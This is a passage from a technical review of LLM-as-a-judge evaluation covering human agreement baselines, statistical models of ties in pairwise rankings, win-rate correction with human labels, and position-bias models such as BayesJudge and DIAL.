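This comparison doesn't show that Gemini was more consistent than a person, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier choice. The human figure includes disagreement between people, while Gemini's compares the model with itself. A like-for-like test would compare two models, or ask the same person again after a long enough break. The human figure is better read as a measure of agreement between people, which was about 85% on easy pairs and 67% on hard ones with ties allowed. The figure for hard pairs is similar to the 63% and 67% on MT-Bench.

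Feng and colleagues propose testing judges by their consistency instead. Their full test takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7, whereas they estimate that human raters would need 100 days and about $82,000. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels, and 0.89 with errors on RewardBench 2. Consistency is therefore a cheap and useful test for comparing judges, but these correlations depend on trusted labels, and a consistency test cannot detect a fixed preference, such as one for bold text.

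The argument against human votes is much stronger for questions of correctness than for questions of taste. A vote on which proof is correct is only as good as the voter's ability to check the proofs. For open-ended questions, it is hard to name a standard other than people's opinions, and a vote on which post about Hawaii is more engaging is direct evidence of what readers like, even if other readers disagree.

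### As good as another person?

Developers often justify a judge by showing that it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) offers some of the best evidence for this claim. It compared a judge with 288 people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, who assessed written arguments. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the judge is closer to the rest, so no one's vote is compared with a standard that includes it. In 84.1% of cases, the judge was at least as close as the person left out.

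The people in that study agreed with one another 56.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.118, where 0 means chance-level agreement. With so little agreement, matching the group as well as an individual does is an easy standard to meet. The judge exceeded it, matching the majority in 72.0% of cases.

How often people agree with each other can vary widely between tasks, so this baseline should come from the same pairs used to measure the judge's agreement with people. *MindTailor* instead used the MT-Bench figures of 63% and 81% as the baseline for emotional-support replies. People might agree much more or much less about those replies than about answers to MT-Bench questions.

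A judge that is as accurate as one person may still be less accurate than a majority vote of several people. Suppose that each person picks the better answer 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority vote of three people is then right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. A judge that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than any one of these people but less accurate than three voting together. Asking the judge again helps little if it makes the same mistakes each time, and *LLMAdBench* suggests that asking other models may not help much either. Human errors aren't fully independent, since many people prefer long answers, but the opinions of a varied group are probably more independent than repeated calls to one judge.

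A strong judge is a reasonable substitute for one employee's vote on most open-ended questions, and it is cheaper and faster. But showing that it is as good as another person doesn't justify using it in place of a panel of experts, because the comparison is only with single votes.

### What agreement cannot show

The accuracy of a judge's win rate depends on the direction of its errors as well as their number. Suppose people prefer model X on 50 of 100 pairs and a judge agrees with them on 85. If the 15 disagreements all favor X, its win rate rises from 50% to 65%. If they are split almost evenly between the two models, it hardly changes. A judge that agreed with people on only 70 pairs could give a more accurate win rate if its errors canceled out. Methods for correcting a win rate must therefore account for both the direction and the number of errors.

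An agreement rate measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. The MT-Bench votes compare answers from six models from 2023, some of them very weak. Current models give better answers that are often closer in quality, and agreement in 2023 was lowest for the models closest in quality. A developer who plans to rely on a judge should collect human votes on answers from the models being compared, with enough close pairs to measure agreement on those separately.

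Above all, agreement with votes does not show that the preferred answer is correct, because a judge and a voter who both miss an error will agree. Many of the GPT-4 reference solutions for MT-Bench were wrong. If voters saw the same solutions as the judge, a mistake in a solution could lead both to the same wrong choice and raise their agreement.

Norman and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with human votes can differ widely from its agreement with correctness labels. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same kappa with MT-Bench voters, 0.451 and 0.457, but on JudgeBench, where the labels indicate correctness, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.309 and GPT-5.4 had 0.606. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and 5th. A developer choosing between Llama and MiniMax by agreement with MT-Bench voters would have picked Llama, which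 was much worse at recognizing correct answers. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so the type of label doesn't account for all of the difference.

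## Human ties and the statistics of ranking

Ties make up between 10% and 40% of the votes in the human preference datasets discussed below, so a ranking of models depends partly on how it treats them. Some rankings drop ties, others count a tie as half a win for each model, and a few model the probability of a tie separately. The same choice arises for ties created by the swap rule.

### When people vote for a tie

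People declare ties more often when two models are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined pairs of models in Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 votes with a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among near-equal pairs, in which neither model won more than 60% of the votes with a winner. Across all pairs, the tie rate correlated at −0.575 with the size of the winner's lead. Only 6 of the 34 pairs in the paper's main analysis were near-equal, though.

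Close pairs also need the most votes. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about this many votes with a winner:

votes = 2.63 / (win rate − ½)²

For a model that wins 56% of the votes that aren't ties, that is about 730 votes. If 21% of voters declare a tie, it takes about 925 votes to get 730 with a winner.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also counted ties as half wins, which raised the required number of votes for a closely matched pair by about 60%. This increase is probably too large. Half wins shrink the lead, but they also make the results less variable, and the formula includes only the first effect. For nearly equal models the two effects almost cancel, so the test needs about as many non-tied votes as it would without ties. If 21% of votes are ties, collecting that many takes about 27% more votes in total.

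A tie may also reflect the question more than the models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both answer correctly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this idea on 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 web searches and 30,000 conversations about images, all from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots. About 30% to 40% of the votes in each collection were ties.

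Tang and colleagues used four rating systems, including Elo, which comes from chess. Elo updates a model's rating after every vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. The higher-rated model's expected score is above ½, so a tie lowers its rating and raises its opponent's. The researchers went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. They then repeated this but left the ratings unchanged after ties.

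Ignoring ties when updating ratings made the predictions more accurate, even though the test still included ties. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed for matching players on Xbox Live, to 3.0% for Elo. The absolute gains were small; Elo's accuracy on the search data, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring ties.

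To see which questions produce ties, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the competing models' ratings mattered much less, with ties still 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

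The two analyses covered different ranges of models, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that ties concentrate among close models. In the 34 heavily sampled pairs, the stronger model's median win rate was about 82%, so many of the contests were lopsided. If the 55 text models in the newer data were closer in strength, the smaller differences in their ratings would have had less effect on the tie rate. The two analyses may also define ties differently. The newer data have far more ties, perhaps because they count votes that both answers are bad as ties. A tie is therefore some evidence that two models are equal, but weak evidence when all the models are of similar strength or the question is easy.

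### The Bradley-Terry model

A simple win rate is misleading if some models face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model solves this by giving every model a strength. If models X and Y have strengths x and y, then

P(X beats Y) = x / (x + y)

If X has a strength of 2 and its opponent has a strength of 1, X wins 67% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every strength doesn't change the win probabilities. Leaderboards usually show the logarithm of the strength, and on the Elo scale a ratio of 2 to 1 is a difference of about 120 points.

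The statistical model can also rank two language models that have not been compared directly. If X beats Y by 2 to 1 and Y beats Z by 2 to 1, X should beat Z by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. This prediction assumes that a single strength is enough to describe each language model. It will fail if Z is good at exactly the questions that X gets wrong.

The formula doesn't allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Chatbot Arena method that counted each tie as half a win for both sides. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) did the same in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, where they ranked text classifiers and gave the win to whichever output was closer to the correct label. In one experiment 88% of comparisons were ties, and they concluded that rankings with so many ties need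 many comparisons to become stable. In another, about two-thirds were ties and the ranking stayed the same across random samples. A ranking can therefore be stable despite a high tie rate, but it takes more comparisons.

### Giving ties their own probability

Two extensions from the 1960s and 1970s treat a tie as a third outcome. In the Rao-Kupper model, a voter notices a difference only when it exceeds a threshold. The tie parameter ν is at least 1, and a higher value means a higher threshold:

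P(X wins) = x / (x + νy)

P(Y wins) = y / (νx + y)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)xy / [(x + νy)(νx + y)]

The Davidson model instead adds a term for ties to the Bradley-Terry formula. Here ν can be any positive number:

P(X wins) = x / (x + y + ν√(xy))

P(Y wins) = y / (x + y + ν√(xy))

P(tie) = ν√(xy) / (x + y + ν√(xy))

If X has strength 2, its opponent has strength 1 and ν = 0.5, the Davidson tie term is 0.5 × √2, or 0.707, and the denominator is 3.707. X wins 54% of the time, loses 27% and ties 19%. The table compares this with a Rao-Kupper model with ν = 1.5. Both give 20% ties when the strengths are equal.

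| Strengths of X and Y | Davidson: win / loss / tie | Rao-Kupper: win / loss / tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 40% / 40% / 20% |
| 2 and 1 | 54% / 27% / 19% | 57% / 25% / 18% |
| 8 and 1 | 77% / 10% / 14% | 84% / 8% / 8% |

Ties become rarer in both models as the gap in strength grows, but faster in Rao-Kupper. Dropping ties doesn't distort the strengths in the Davidson model, where the remaining wins and losses still have a ratio of exactly 2 to 1. In the Rao-Kupper model, the ratio becomes 2.3 to 1, which exaggerates the gap. Counting the Davidson ties as half wins understates the gap, because X's score is then 63.5%, which corresponds to a strength ratio of only 1.7 to 1 in a Bradley-Terry fit.

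Ameli and colleagues fitted these models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single tie parameter for all pairs, both extensions had errors of more than 10% when predicting ties. When they instead gave each pair its own value, calculated from contributions by its two language models, the errors in fitting the ties fell by a factor of about 100.

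Much of that improvement may come from flexibility. The version behind Ameli and colleagues' main ranking has 20 tie parameters for each language model, or 2,580 in total, to describe 3,455 pairs. They also report better predictions, so the extra parameters probably capture something real, such as models that often give nearly the same answer. The order at the top of the leaderboard stayed nearly the same across a dozen statistical models, while lower positions moved more. A simple method is therefore enough to identify the leading models, but predicting how often two models will tie requires a more detailed one.

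### What the swap rule does to a win rate

The ties that the swap rule creates can be studied with a simpler model. Suppose that a judge never declares a tie. On a share b of pairs it follows position, choosing the same position in both orders. On the rest, it prefers model A's answer with probability p, whatever the order. The swap rule then gives these results:

A wins = (1 − b)p

B wins = (1 − b)(1 − p)

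ties = b

With ties as half wins, A's expected score is

(1 − b)p + b/2

Judging each pair once in a random order gives the same expected score. On the pairs where the judge follows position, A's answer is in the favored position half the time, so A again gets b/2.

Take b = 0.3 and p = 0.6. Under the swap rule, A wins 42% of pairs, B wins 28% and 30% are ties. A scores 0.57 with ties as half wins and 0.42/0.70 = 0.60 without ties. Half wins have reduced A's lead over an even score from 10 points to 7, because

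score − ½ = (1 − b)(p − ½)

When ties count as half wins, the lead shrinks as the judge follows position more often, but dropping the ties gives 0.60 for any value of b.

This supports dropping ties only if 0.60 is the right figure for the full set of pairs. For that to hold, whether the judge chooses by position on a pair must be unrelated to which answer is better. The swap experiments make this doubtful, since judges change their verdicts most often on close pairs, and A's advantage may be smaller on those.

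Suppose the judge's stable verdicts match people's preferences and people would split evenly on the other 30% of pairs. A's true win rate is then 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, so counting each tie as half a win gives the right rate, and dropping ties gives one that is too high. If people would instead prefer A on 70% of those pairs, the true rate is 0.63, and both methods give too low a rate. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other data, such as human votes on a sample of the inconsistent pairs.

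### Correcting a judged win rate with human labels

Human votes can also correct for a judge that favors one model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from medical screening. A test that misses some illnesses and raises some false alarms gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is, but anyone who knows both error rates can correct it.

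For a comparison of model X with an opponent, the method needs two rates from a set of pairs that both people and the judge have assessed. The first, q₁, is how often the judge picks X when people prefer X. The second, q₀, is how often it picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent. If people prefer X on a share θ of pairs, the judge will pick X on a share

judged win rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

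Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (judged win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that model X's judged win rate is 57%, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. The corrected rate is (0.57 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 45%, so people prefer X's opponent. X looked better because the judge wrongly gives it 30% of the opponent's wins and takes away only 10% of X's own.

The correction adds uncertainty because the two rates are estimates. If the 57% comes from 1,000 pairs and the rates come from 200 human votes, half on pairs where people preferred X, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The true win rate could then be from 34% to 56%, so it isn't clear which model people prefer. In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the judge and take the share of wins in 200 random human votes, which would give a margin of about 7 points.

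Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge is worth using. If q₁ and q₀ are equal and verdicts are unlimited, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the same number of human votes alone. When both are 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise for true win rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes reached this standard, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

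Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models from 2023. They used 10% of the human-labeled pairs to estimate the error rates of GPT-4.1-mini and the other 90% to check the result. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for every model. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judged win rate. It can be more precise, but it becomes biased if X wins more often in the human-labeled pairs than in the pairs under test. Lee and colleagues' correction allows for this difference as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. That is a strong assumption for pairwise judging, because judges agree with people less often when the models are close in quality. Error rates measured on unevenly matched models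 will therefore be too low for similar ones. The human votes should come from the same models and kinds of question as the comparison.

The formula also covers only two outcomes. With ties, the two rates become a three-by-three table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human label. Estimating its nine entries takes more votes, especially if few votes are ties.

### Estimating order effects within the ranking

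Two systems from 2026 estimate a judge's position bias and its preferences together, so that inconsistent verdicts provide information instead of becoming ties. Both express the bias as a shift in log-odds, which often changes the verdict when the judge's preference is weak and seldom when it is strong. These models can therefore represent a judge that is inconsistent mainly on close pairs, unlike the simple model of the swap rule.

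#### BayesJudge

*BayesJudge* gives each pair of answers a preference θ and a tie tendency τ. The probabilities that X wins, the answers tie and Y wins are proportional to

e^θ, e^τ and e^(−θ)

This is the Davidson model in different notation. Strengths of 2 and 1 with a tie parameter of 0.5 correspond to θ = 0.35 and τ = −0.69. For a judge with position effect β, θ becomes θ + β when X comes first and θ − β when X comes second. If β is 0.5 in this example, the judge picks X 72% of the time when X comes first and 34% when it comes second. An unbiased judge would pick X 54% of the time in either order.

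On news summaries, the estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative value favors the second answer. Since β raises one exponent and lowers the other, the odds of choosing the second of two equally good summaries are e^(2|β|) to 1. That is about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. (Counting β only once would give 10 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far too low.)

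The model also gives each human rater a table of error rates, such as how often the rater reports a tie when they prefer X. It updates all its estimates after every pair and reports a probability for each of the three outcomes. In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, it estimated a β of 0.01 for a judge designed to be unbiased and 1.40 for one designed to favor the first answer. When the simulated raters had to replace their ties with random choices, its estimated tie probabilities stayed about 10 percentage points off.

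Real data have no known true values to check estimates against, so the researchers hid one rater's labels and predicted them from the other raters and the judge. On MT-Bench pairs with two human votes each, *BayesJudge* predicted 71.3% of the hidden votes correctly, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative. The test set was a fifth of 303 pairs, or about 122 hidden votes, so the lead is about five votes and could easily be chance.

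The news summaries had no answer key, so the model had to infer which raters were making errors. With the judge included, it predicted 65.3% of expert labels and 42.3% of crowdworkers' labels. Without the judge, it predicted 43.7% of expert labels and 68.9% of crowdworkers' labels. The five crowdworkers outnumbered the three experts, but the judge's verdicts moved the inferred consensus toward the experts. A statistical model can therefore estimate who departs from a consensus, but that consensus depends partly on the mix of raters and judges.

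*BayesJudge* assumes that each judge's position effect and each rater's error rates stay the same across pairs. It doesn't model other biases, such as a preference for length, so their effects are counted as differences in answer quality. It also estimates a preference for each pair of answers, so ranking the models takes a further step.

#### DIAL

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, rank the models directly. Their method fits a Bradley-Terry model with an order effect for each judge:

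log-odds of picking X = score of X − score of Y ± order effect

The sign is positive when X comes first and negative when X comes second. The scores are logarithms of the Bradley-Terry strengths, so once the model has estimated the order effect, they give the judge's ranking with that effect removed.

Averaging a judge's choices over the two answer orders doesn't give the same win rate as an unbiased judge. Suppose that X is twice as strong as Y and the judge has an order effect of 1 in log-odds. It picks X 84.5% of the time when X comes first and 42.4% when X comes second. The average is 63.4%, but an unbiased judge would pick X 66.7% of the time. Cai and colleagues show that such averages generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. The misfit is small in this example, and it matters less than the loss of about three percentage points between X and Y. If Y is also twice as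 strong as Z, the averages for X against Y and Y against Z imply that X beats Z 75.0% of the time, and the actual average is 75.6%.

A full ranking can also reveal the order effect when no pair appears in both orders. If the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves three times the order effect. This assumes that each model has a single score that holds against every opponent. An isolated pair must be judged in both orders to reveal the effect.

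The second stage connects the judges to people. In its simplest form, *DIAL* assumes that human scores are a multiple of the judges' shared scores. For 20 models, human votes then have to determine one number instead of 19, so far fewer are needed. If people and judges disagree about the ranking, however, this assumption keeps the error in place however many votes arrive. An adaptive version therefore minimizes

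error on human votes + λ × error on judge verdicts

When λ is zero, the method uses only the human votes, and when λ is very large, it first fixes the ranking pattern from the judges. It chooses λ by estimating how well each value would predict a human vote not used in the fitting.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another collection of human-labeled comparisons. To test the effect of answer order, they showed five order-sensitive judges nearly all pairs in one order, with 5% swapped. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, and adding eight artificial judges that chose by position alone made it worse still. DIAL's predictions remained stable on all three benchmarks.

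*DIAL* has another advantage: it ranked the models on Chatbot Arena well even with fewer than 800 human votes. A Bradley-Terry ranking from human votes alone needed 800 before it worked in every random split. With fewer votes, some models may win or lose all their comparisons, which pushes their estimated strengths toward infinity or zero. With 800 or more, *DIAL* had little advantage over a simpler method that first ranks the models by human votes and then adjusts the judges' scores to fit. The two methods' rank correlations with held-out human votes differed by at most 0.013, and the simpler method was measurably better at 3,200 votes.

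DIAL has no term for ties, and Cai and colleagues list a tie model as future work. A developer whose judge declares many ties would have to drop them, split them or extend the model. DIAL also assumes that verdicts are independent and that each judge's order effect is the same for every pair. GPT-4 had almost no preference for either position on chat questions but favored the first answer on software designs. To represent a judge like this with DIAL or *BayesJudge*, a developer would have to fit the two kinds of question separately.
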